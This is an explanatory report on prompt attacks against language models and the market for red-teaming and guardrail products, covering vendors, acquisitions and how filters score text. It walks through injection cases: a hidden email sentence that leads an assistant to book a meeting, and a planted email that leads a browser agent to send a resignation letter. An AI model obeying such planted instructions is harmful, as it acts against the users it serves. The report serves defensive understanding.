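# The market for language model security testing and guardrail products

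## What are prompt attacks, and why can they not simply be patched?

Large language models are programs that continue text. Companies build them into chatbots, search engines and assistants that sort email. These products rely on the model to follow some of the text it receives, such as the company's instructions and the customer's request, and to treat the rest only as information. A prompt attack is text written to make the model act against the wishes of the company that trained it, the organisation that deployed it or the person using it.

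Companies sell mainly two products in response to these attacks. Red teaming tests a system by attacking it. A guardrail is software outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or the model's attempts to use other programs, and blocks some of them. Neither product repairs the underlying weakness, which lies in how a model takes in text.

### One stream of text

Each time someone uses an assistant, the software around the model assembles one long document. It usually opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions of the organisation running the assistant, in ordinary prose. The user's request comes next, followed by anything the system has fetched, such as emails, web pages or files. The software splits the document into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes likely next tokens one at a time. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the tokens as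 a single sequence passing through the same layers of the network, with no hard boundary between instructions and data, although the sources deserve very different amounts of trust.

Suppose that Maria, an editor at a small publisher, has an assistant that can read her mailbox and manage her calendar. A printing firm emails her a price list with a sentence near the bottom, in pale grey type, telling automated assistants to book an hour's sales call for Thursday. Nothing happens until Maria asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. The software then pastes the messages below her request, labels them as email, and passes everything to the model. The model receives both Maria's request and the printer's in the same document, in plain English. If the model's training works, it produces a summary, perhaps with a remark about the odd sentence. If the training fails, the model outputs a command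 to the calendar program, and the surrounding software carries it out because booking appointments is part of the assistant's job. The sales call then appears in Maria's diary, although nobody stole a password and no component malfunctioned in a programmer's sense of the word.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a larger version of Maria's problem. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can click and type for its user. In a demonstration, OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the planted email while working and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

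The labels should prevent this, since developers train their models to give text marked as a user's request more authority than text marked as a fetched document. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of several models to find out why the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested text whose style did not match its label, such as a passage labelled as a fetched document but phrased like a user's request. The classifier mostly identified such text as the user's.

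This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That correlation could have another cause, but when they rewrote a set of attacks to keep the argument and remove the imitated style, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 61% to 10%. If the wording tends to outweigh the developer's labels, attackers have an advantage because they control the wording.

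### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants output that the model is meant to refuse. The rules under attack are usually the developer's, and the people harmed, if any, are often outside the conversation. A prompt injection plants instructions that the system then follows. When the user types them in, the injection is direct, and the victim is typically the organisation running the product, because its hidden instructions leak or its tools do something it never offered to the public. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* describes how attackers extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine this way. When the instructions sit in a web page, email or file that the model reads, the injection is indirect. The attacker is then a third party who may never touch the system. In many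 cases the victim is the user, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and Maria is one such user.

People in the field use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" inconsistently. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it for jailbreaking. On his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the model's safety training. NIST counts a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. Two widely used threat catalogues, from the software-security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE, list jailbreaks under prompt injection.

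This confusion extends to marketing. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by a company in the market, acknowledges that product pages advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean. A filter that catches users asking for forbidden content may give Maria no protection, because her own request was harmless.

### The comparison with databases

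On 8 December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which sets out the official case against expecting a fix. The author was David C, its technical director for platforms research; the agency does not disclose most surnames.

SQL is the language in which many websites query their databases. Early sites often built a query by pasting whatever a visitor had typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a surname could extend the command, and so read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database has already parsed the command by the time it fills in the blank, so it can only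 treat the text as a value to look up. This separation holds for every input, so the programmer does not need to anticipate or recognise attacks.

The fix for SQL injection cannot be applied to language models. It relies on the database engine treating commands and data as different kinds of thing, whereas a model, argues David C of the NCSC, has only the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over text in the data that resembles an instruction, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but in his view all three impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. Nine months earlier, NIST had called the flaw "similar" to the one behind SQL injection. The two bodies hardly disagree about the flaw itself, but the NCSC rejects the inference that a similar flaw will have a similar fix.

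David C prefers an older concept, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is an "inherently confusable" one. He concludes that some risk will always remain, whatever product or appliance is used, and that if an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the job may be the wrong one for a language model. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* goes further and reports a consensus that the only way to avoid the attacks is to give up language models altogether, an option it describes as no longer possible.

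He says some products and services do reduce the risk, but he advises buyers to "beware any that claim they can 'stop' prompt injection" and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. If builders ignore the problem, he expects prompt injection to follow the pattern of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most had protected them. The Record links SQL injection to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government.

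### How far retraining goes

The NCSC's conclusion is more guarded than some retellings. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, and that there is "a good chance" it won't be. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, states that prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader replied beneath the post that the paper Schneier relied on concerned jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The reader seems right that nobody has shown prevention to be impossible for every conceivable model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several research directions, including blocks of data that the model cannot execute and outside programs that decide which content may authorise an action. *Post-Training Large Language Models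 with LLMON* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to read a marked block of data without obeying it. But such training only gives a model a tendency to ignore instructions in the block, whereas a database is built to guarantee that the values in a parameterised query are not run as commands.

A model's learned resistance to prompt attacks can become quite reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of a successful indirect injection against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The company also built 129 browser tasks containing attacks and allowed ten attempts at each. Against Opus 5, 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards.

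These are large improvements that should matter to a deployer choosing a model, but they come from a developer testing its own product, and the same document also reports weaker results. In programming tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, and in 4 even with an additional layer of detection. Another Claude model, Mythos 5, did nearly as well as Opus 5 in the 15-attempt test, at 2.6%, but 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser test without safeguards. Resistance learned in one setting evidently does not carry over reliably to another.

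Ye and colleagues suggest this is because current defences rely mostly on a text's resemblance to attacks the model met in training, rather than on the model recognising where the text came from. That would also explain why retraining doesn't work like a patch. OpenAI trains its browser assistant against each new class of attack that its automated attacker finds and then sends the updated model to every user, but it still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Even if only one attempt in 500 succeeds, an attacker who sends the same email to 100,000 assistants can expect about 200 of them to comply, whereas no injection attempts would succeed against a correctly parameterised database query.

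### Who can see and change what

If nobody can remove the weakness, the remaining work falls to several parties, none of whom has a view of the whole system.

The developer trains the model, can examine its internal workings and can retrain it. It also has information that it withholds from everyone else. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker learns from the target model's full reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users. The deployer builds the model into a product or otherwise puts it to use. It writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and permissions, decides which outside documents the model will read, and can keep logs. It can sometimes train the model further, but if it rents access from a developer, it generally has to accept the model's underlying resistance to attacks. NIST notes that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications built on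 it, and that each application may add new routes of attack.

In this report, a vendor is a company that sells security testing or guardrails. A guardrail screens the traffic that the deployer routes through it and can block some of it. A testing service attacks the system, observes how it responds, and can recommend repairs. Neither ordinarily has access to the internals of another company's model. An auditor examines a system as far as its access allows and reports on it to someone other than its maker, but doesn't change the system itself. Some developers and cloud companies also sell guardrails, so one company may have more than one of these roles.

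This division leads to arguments about blame. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which also never go away. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its own model. The objection is reasonable, especially for someone like Maria, who could not have seen the grey sentence. It is weaker for a deployer that gave an assistant unnecessary access to payments, because the developer did not control that decision.

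### Agents and the first paying customers

When models could only produce text, a successful attack usually resulted in an embarrassing or harmful paragraph. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools, for example by sending email or changing files. David C gauges the danger by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and asking what the worst outcome would be. Agents also give attackers more ways in. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement that a browser agent encounters as a possible source of malicious instructions.

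Prompt attacks have begun to appear outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The same month, Constantin (2026) described in *AI agent security* how four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, and he traced all four attacks to one flaw. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. These reports do not establish how often such attacks succeed against working businesses, but security departments can use them to support budget requests.

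The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends filters for prompt injection, layered guardrails, red teaming and regular third-party reviews, which is close to a full list of what the market sells. The NCSC helped write it five months after issuing its warning about suppliers. The two positions are compatible, because the guidance claims only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks. A deployer that cannot retrain its model, and has already connected it to company email, can therefore find official support for buying a guardrail, but not for assuming that the guardrail will solve the problem.

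## What is for sale, who sells it, and who has been buying the sellers?

Deployers can buy attack testing, guardrails, gateways that carry all of an organisation's model traffic, and filters that cloud companies and model developers bundle with their own services. Product names vary between vendors, so the products are easier to tell apart by what each would do about Maria's assistant, which booked a sales call because a printing firm's email instructed it to. A testing service would send the assistant many similar emails before the publisher deployed it, and would report which ones it followed. A guardrail would inspect the email on its way to the model and might block it. A gateway would sit between the assistant and the calendar program and could refuse the booking. A bundled filter would work much like the guardrail, but the publisher would switch it on in its account with the company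 that already runs the model.

### What the buyer gets

Attack testing gives the deployer a list of weaknesses to repair. Dreadnode, a startup, launches simulated attacks on agents and ranks what it finds by severity, according to Deutscher (2026) in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. The company claims more than 100 attack tactics. It also looks for flaws in the MCP servers that an agent uses, which are programs that connect outside tools to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Promptfoo lets programmers run simulated injections, jailbreaks and data leaks during ordinary software development, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Lakera, based in Zurich and San Francisco, sells its testing as Lakera Red.

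Guardrails work while the product is in use. Lakera sells Lakera Red for use before launch and Lakera Guard, its guardrail product, for use afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*. Fiddler AI also covers both periods. Before launch, its software tests combinations of model and settings to find the least risky one, and it lets developers trace a bad output back to the processing step that caused it. After launch, a set of specialised models called Centor filters malicious prompts and harmful output. Fiddler says this adds less than 80 milliseconds per request, which matters to buyers because a guardrail slows down every request, including harmless ones. CalypsoAI sells guardrails that sit where an application calls its model. Operant AI wants its defences built into the systems that run the models, and it began recruiting infrastructure companies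 to do this in March 2026, according to Alspach (2026) in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*.

A gateway is a checkpoint through which an organisation routes its model traffic. It usually contains guardrails, and differs from them mostly in where it sits and how much traffic it can inspect. Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought, sells one for tool connections. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes a gateway between AI applications and more than 13,000 known MCP servers. It intercepts every call and response, gives each server a risk score, and then allows, blocks, filters or redacts the traffic. Aurascape launched a competing product, the Zero-Bypass MCP Gateway, in March 2026. The name refers to the weakness of all gateways, which have no effect on traffic that goes around them. AIR Security sells what it calls a firewall for agents, which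 checks add-ons and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

The bundles come from companies that most deployers already pay. Amazon offers Bedrock Guardrails with Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. Microsoft's Azure cloud has Prompt Shields, which checks both what a user types and the documents a model is about to read, so it addresses jailbreaks and indirect injection. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and responses. Model developers also have their own protections, such as the safeguards Anthropic switched on and off in its browser tests. A deployer that uses a bundle avoids vetting a new supplier and negotiating another contract, and a small publisher may choose one for that reason regardless of detection rates.

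Few vendors fit into only one of these groups. Pillar Security offers discovery of a company's AI systems, red teaming and guardrails. Straiker and Noma Security sell similar combinations for agents, though Alspach mentions testing only for Straiker. Analysts also divide the market in different ways. Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) sorts it into four uses, one of which, controlling what data employees give to AI services, has little to do with prompt attacks. A company can therefore succeed in "AI security" without blocking prompt injections.

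### The free tools and their owners

Much of this software also exists in free, open-source versions. Nvidia's garak scans a model by sending it large collections of known attacks and recording the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit that specialists use to build their own automated attacks. Promptfoo also began as an open-source testing tool, and the company sold a commercial platform alongside it.

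LLM Guard is a collection of scanners that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for what a conversation may contain and add other filters. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for prompt attacks with checks on an agent's reasoning and on the code it writes.

Two of the six tools have changed owners. A startup called Laiyer AI wrote LLM Guard. Protect AI bought Laiyer in January 2024, and Palo Alto Networks, a large maker of firewalls and other security products, bought Protect AI in 2025. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in 2026 and said at the time that it would continue to improve the open-source project. A tool's public repository is better evidence of ongoing maintenance than a statement like this, because it shows when the maintainers last released a version and whether they answer bug reports.

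An open licence protects users to some degree, since other programmers can copy the code and continue developing it if the owner loses interest. But attack collections and detection models go out of date faster than most software, because attackers keep changing their wording, and someone has to pay to update them. For all six, a company with a larger business in models, chips, cloud services or security products currently pays, and none belongs to an independent foundation.

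### Who bought whom

Established security companies have bought most of the best-known startups. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, published in autumn 2025 by the technology advisory firm Forrester, counts eight such deals in 18 months, worth more than $2.0 billion in total. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted specialists and a faster route to market, and above all did not want to be "the only major player without an AI security story". The startups also had reasons to sell, since their customers' budgets were tight and a young company struggles to meet every country's demands for local staff and infrastructure.

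Early press reports of acquisition prices in this market tend to run above what the buyers later record. When Check Point, an Israeli firewall company, announced its purchase of Lakera, SecurityWeek estimated the price at $300 million. Check Point (2026) put the cost at approximately $190 million in net cash in its results for the year. Forrester lists $260 million for Pangea, which sells filters for prompts. In its annual report, the buyer, CrowdStrike, recorded $212.1 million in net cash and $10.6 million in awards to Pangea's staff. For Prompt Security, SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cites an Israeli newspaper's figure of $250 million to $300 million, while Reuters' *SentinelOne Inc. Completes $180 Million Prompt Security Acquisition with Cash and Stock* (2025) gives about $180 million for the completed deal.

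The early reports for these three companies add up to $810 million, using the lower press figure for Prompt Security, and the later figures add up to about $593 million, 27% less. Differences in definition probably explain some of the gap. A net cash figure leaves out cash the startup already had, and CrowdStrike excluded awards that Pangea's employees would earn only by staying on. A journalist's source may well have counted both. Even so, the prices below that rest only on press reports or analysts' estimates could be too high by a similar margin.

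F5, which makes equipment and software for managing application traffic, bought CalypsoAI and announced the $180 million price itself. Anaconda, which distributes software for the Python programming language, bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). The dates are those of the announcements.

| Company bought | Buyer | Date | Price | Basis for the price |
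|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | about $500 million | Reported: estimate in Forrester |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million | Reported: Forrester |
| Apex Security | Tenable | May 2025 | about $105 million | Reported: Forrester |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | about $180 million in cash and shares | Reported at completion: Reuters |
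| Aim Security | Cato Networks | September 2025 | $300–350 million | Reported: Forrester |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | Disclosed: F5 |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $222.7 million, including awards | Disclosed: CrowdStrike |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | about $190 million net cash | Disclosed: Check Point |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | undisclosed | Reported valuation in 2025 was $86 million: SecurityWeek |
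| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | — | — |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | $495 million together | Reported by the Wall Street Journal: Deutscher |

Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of the last figure, or close to $400 million, which would leave roughly $100 million for Dreadnode. If that split is right, CrowdStrike paid much more for the company that monitors and filters agents than for the one that attacks them. But Fiddler also does testing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how buyers value testing alone.

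Palo Alto's accounts are consistent with the largest price in the table, $650 million for Protect AI, but don't confirm it. The company's cash-flow statement for the year to July 2025 shows a combined $1,054.4 million for all of that year's acquisitions (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

CrowdStrike's accounts give more detail about its purchase of Pangea. When one company buys another, it assigns part of the price to identifiable assets, such as technology and customer relationships, and records the rest as goodwill. CrowdStrike valued Pangea's technology at $13.2 million, about 6% of the price, and recorded $209.9 million as goodwill. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Pangea's workforce, planned growth in new markets and the benefits of combining the two businesses.

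Goodwill makes up most of the price in many software acquisitions. In three other purchases described in the same CrowdStrike annual report, technology and customer relationships together made up between 8% and 15% of the price. Pangea's share was lower, but not by much. Still, the figures suggest that CrowdStrike paid mostly for a team and a quick entry into the market, and little for filters that a competitor could not have built.

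### What the buyers do with them

The security companies generally fold what they buy into a larger subscription. CrowdStrike (2025) announced Pangea as an extension of Falcon, its main platform, and promised the industry's first complete "AI detection and response" product. A year later it said it would use Dreadnode's findings in Falcon Guardian, a product that maps the agents in a company's systems and recommends improvements. In the same announcement, it introduced a switch that lets administrators shut down a misbehaving agent and cut off its network access. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) presents the purchases as a response to risks in agents' behaviour that conventional security tools cannot catch.

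This is convenient for customers because the filter comes inside a product they already run. But Forrester warns that integration takes time, and advises buyers to ask which features exist now, which are only planned, and whether the vendor will charge for them separately. A company that chose Lakera or CalypsoAI as a specialist supplier now has a contract with a firm for which prompt attacks are one concern among dozens.

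OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo differs from the other deals because the buyer develops models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the technology will go into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for organisations that build and manage agents. Frontier's customers should get automated red teaming and records of the results. The deal also gives OpenAI ownership of a tool that many companies use to test models, including OpenAI's own and its competitors'.

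Anthropic has also bought a security company, but for a different purpose. In October 2026 it acquired Opaque Systems, whose technology lets AI systems work with sensitive data while the hardware keeps that data protected (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). This guards against people who have access to the machine, but it would not have stopped Maria's assistant from following the printer's instructions.

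These deals are a small share of cybersecurity acquisitions. SecurityWeek tracked 426 acquisitions in 2025, and 13 of them involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. The pace may have picked up since. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, writes that much of the year's dealmaking aimed to bring AI tools in-house, and Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 cybersecurity deals of all kinds in October.

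### New money, and how large the market is

Investors are still funding independent vendors as platform companies acquire the older ones. Straiker raised $64 million in June 2026. HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million round on 2 September, and AIR Security launched publicly the next day with $50 million in funding. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* puts HiddenLayer's total funding at more than $155 million and also mentions a $140 million round for Alice, which sells model defences and guardrails. By comparison, Pillar raised $9 million in its seed round in April 2025.

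Alongside its announcement, HiddenLayer said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold and that it had signed more than 50 new customers for its platform. It gave no starting figure for revenue, so the increase could have been from $500,000 to $5 million or far larger. The company also said it helps "a leading frontier model provider", which it did not name, to protect more than 700 million weekly users.

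Forecasts of the market's size have a similar problem, because the large figures usually cover a broader market. McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise* cites a $220 billion market growing at roughly 13% a year, and Digital Watch's *Top cybersecurity vendors double down on AI-powered platforms* repeats a forecast by the research firm IDC that spending will reach $377 billion by 2028. Both figures cover all of cybersecurity, so nobody can work out from them what companies spend on stopping prompt attacks. McKinsey is a consultancy and addresses its article to cybersecurity providers, who are potential clients, while IDC sells market data and forecasts. Both firms do better business when companies believe a market is worth entering, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

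Vendors' own sales are a firmer guide. Palo Alto's AI security product line, Prisma AIRS, had more than 100 customers in the quarter to January 2026, over three times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Eberly in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*. That is still few customers for a company whose newer security products together had $6.33 billion in annual recurring revenue. Prisma AIRS also covers more than prompt attacks.

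Other buyers' figures also suggest that the market is growing very fast from a small base. Calcalist's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* identifies Prompt Security as one of the fastest-growing parts of SentinelOne's AI security business. F5 expected CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue, and CrowdStrike reported no material effect on its results from Pangea. At the prices they paid, the buyers are betting that this growth will continue.

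### Will injection detection survive as a product?

In October 2026, Zorz asked Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, which kinds of AI security company will last (*Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, 2026). Care thinks standalone prompt injection detection is "on borrowed time" and expects gateways and the model providers' own guardrails to absorb it. He predicts much the same for tools that scan model files for hidden dangers and for most tools that inventory a company's AI systems.

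His reasoning comes from the market for fraud detection, which he helped to define at Gartner, another research firm. Vendors there began by selling separate tools, such as software that recognised a customer's device, or a set of rules for suspicious payments. A lasting market formed only once buyers needed to combine those signals and decide whether to let a payment through as it was being made. Care expects the lasting product for agents to decide, at the moment of action, what an agent may do, taking into account whom it is acting for. In Maria's case, such a system could block the calendar booking without recognising the printer's sentence as an attack, because she had asked for a summary and a summary doesn't require a booking.

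Care's examples are weaker than his argument. He points to Cisco's purchase of Astrix, 1Password's of Apono and Check Point's of Cyata, three companies that work on the identities and permissions of agents and machines. These deals show that big platforms are buying small companies, which nobody disputes. Cyata was also a modest purchase. SecurityWeek cites a report that Check Point paid about $150 million for Cyata and two other companies, including $85 million for one of the other two.

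Lakera, Pangea and CalypsoAI are better evidence for Care's forecast. All three sold protection against prompt attacks and agreed to be acquired within a single week of September 2025. But their buyers were security platforms, and the only company in the table that a model developer bought, Promptfoo, is known for testing. Care therefore looks right that independent detection companies are disappearing, but there is less evidence so far that model providers are taking over their work.

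Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures holds the opposite view. He argues that HiddenLayer's growth shows security teams have concluded that "AI needs its own category of protection". Hatfield's firm has invested in HiddenLayer, so he has a financial interest in that view, though the investors did back it with $100 million. The two men may disagree less than it appears, because HiddenLayer sells attack simulation, checks on the origin of models and protection for coding agents, and could do well even if nobody paid separately for injection detection again.

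Other observers lean towards Care. McKinsey expects vendors to rebuild existing kinds of security product around AI instead of creating new ones. The consultancy Wavestone sees clear consolidation, and TechTarget's *Making sense of cybersecurity's converging categories* reports that separate kinds of product have begun to merge.

The best commercial argument for an independent vendor is that many deployers use models from several developers. A developer's built-in guardrail covers its own models, so a company with three suppliers would have to understand and configure three sets of protections. SentinelOne advertises Prompt Security as providing the same safeguards across OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and models that customers run themselves. But gateways also meet that need, as do cloud filters that work with more than one developer's models. To survive on detection alone, a specialist would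 have to catch noticeably more attacks than the filter its customers already have, without blocking more of their ordinary work.

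## How does a guardrail decide what to block?

Most guardrails score each piece of text for how likely it is to be an attack, and block the text when the score passes a threshold. A deployer can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but the guardrail will then block more harmless text too. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. A buyer can therefore learn little from a detection rate without knowing how much harmless text the guardrail blocks at the same threshold.

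### One request, four checkpoints

Microsoft says its guardrails can intervene at four points: the user's input, the tool call (what an agent proposes to send to a tool), the tool response (what the tool sends back) and the final output. It offers the two tool points only for agents and labels them a preview.

Maria asks for a summary of her new mail. The first check passes her harmless request. The assistant then calls the mail program, which returns the messages, including the printer's grey sentence, as a tool response. A guardrail that screens tool responses scores the price list. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, introduces an interface that returns such scores and lets the deployer choose whether to block, pass, retry or log. According to the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, the scores run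 from 0.0 to 1.0, with separate ones for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt. If the price list scores 0.6 for injection, a threshold of 0.5 stops it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through to the model.

If the instruction gets through and the model obeys it, the model proposes a calendar booking, which the guardrail can check before the calendar program receives it. If the booking fails that check, the tool never runs, as the gateway company TrueFoundry points out. The last check is on the output, the summary Maria is about to read. It would be little help to her if the booking has already been made, since the summary itself may be accurate.

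Not every installation covers all four points, so a deployer has to check the connection as well as the product. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, can pass traffic to Lakera for screening, but it leaves out the contents of tool calls. If a reply consists only of a tool call, the gateway releases it unscanned. The printer's booking would therefore not be screened, even though Lakera's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* advertises protection for tool calls.

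The settings also determine what happens when a guardrail blocks something. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual sequence. The guardrail runs all the chosen filters on the input in parallel, and if any filter flags the input, the user gets a message the deployer wrote in advance. Amazon then charges for the check but not for the model. If the input passes, the guardrail checks the model's reply, and can replace it with a similar message or mask sensitive details in it. Microsoft also lets deployers annotate risky text instead of blocking it. This option matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a block in the middle of a task can disrupt the rest of it. If the guardrail rejected Maria's whole batch of mail because of one price list, she would get no summary at all.

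The guardrail can also fail. By default, the AISIX gateway blocks a request if Microsoft's screening service fails or times out, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, part of the gateway's documentation. This is the safer choice, but it makes the assistant unavailable during a filter outage.

### Ways of scoring a text

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts the methods into rules, trained models and language models. Written policies overlap with all three, but some policies work differently enough to need separate treatment.

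Pattern rules look for fixed words or sequences of characters. They run quickly, anyone can read a rule and see why it fired, and Amazon charges nothing for its word filters. They miss reworded attacks, which was the NCSC's complaint about lists of bad phrases, and they block harmless text that contains a listed word. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Lakera, tested a rule that rejected any message containing "password" or "secret" and any reply containing the password the model was guarding. Together with a one-line instruction to keep the password secret, the rule wrongly blocked 3.4% of everyday requests to GPT-4 and 26% of a set of deliberately awkward but harmless requests, such as a question about good ways to protect a password.

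Small classifiers learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta built one, Prompt Guard, by further training an existing general-purpose text model. Wang and colleagues say such classifiers generalise better than rules to new attacks, but the classifiers need a lot of training data and can miss attacks that hide their purpose inside harmless-looking text. This need for data is why Lakera runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password and each attempt gives Lakera a free example.

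A deployer can also give the text to a second language model with instructions to judge it. This model can assess the purpose of the text and explain its verdict, but it needs far more computing power than a small classifier, and the attacker's text may manipulate it too. Pfister and colleagues used the same model as both assistant and checker, and found the checker unexpectedly weak, partly, they think, because the same attacks worked on both. When GPT-4 served as an open-ended chatbot, 39% of attackers failed against the checker, while 93% failed against a long and detailed system prompt. However, the researchers had put more work into the system prompt, and they warn against using these results to rank kinds of defence.

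Written policies can govern text or actions. Lakera lets customers describe in plain language what they want to detect, and an AI assistant compiles the description into pattern rules and rules about meaning. These rules still classify text, so they have the blind spots already described. TrueFoundry's gateway can instead check a tool call against permission rules written in Cedar or OPA, two systems for expressing such rules as code. A rule against adding calendar events during a summary would stop the printer's booking, and checking it takes very little computing. But somebody has to foresee what each task requires, and the rules can't block an attack that only uses actions the task allows. If Maria had asked the assistant to read her mail and book any meetings it mentioned, the rules for that task would have allowed the sales call too.

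Commercial products mix these methods. Google Cloud's Model Armor combines rules, machine-learning models and reasoning models. Some research guardrails instead examine the protected model's internal activity as it runs, but this requires access that an outside vendor rarely has.

How long a check takes depends on the method and the length of the text. Lakera promises less than 40 milliseconds for short prompts and up to about 200 for the longest. Dropbox's *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* reports that prompt length worried several product teams at the file-storage company, where many prompts run to more than 8,000 characters. A competing vendor's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* puts the median delay at 169 milliseconds for Microsoft's filter, 381 for Google's and 445 for Amazon's, with the slowest tenth of Google's checks taking more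 than 1.5 seconds. These figures need confirming, because the vendor gains from making its rivals look slow. The AISIX gateway splits texts into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and has Microsoft's service check them one after another, so a report of 200,000 characters needs 20 calls. At 169 milliseconds each, the calls would take about 3.4 seconds.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, it reported that the company's platform had detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and delays under 50 milliseconds. The announcement does not identify the test set or the threshold behind these figures.

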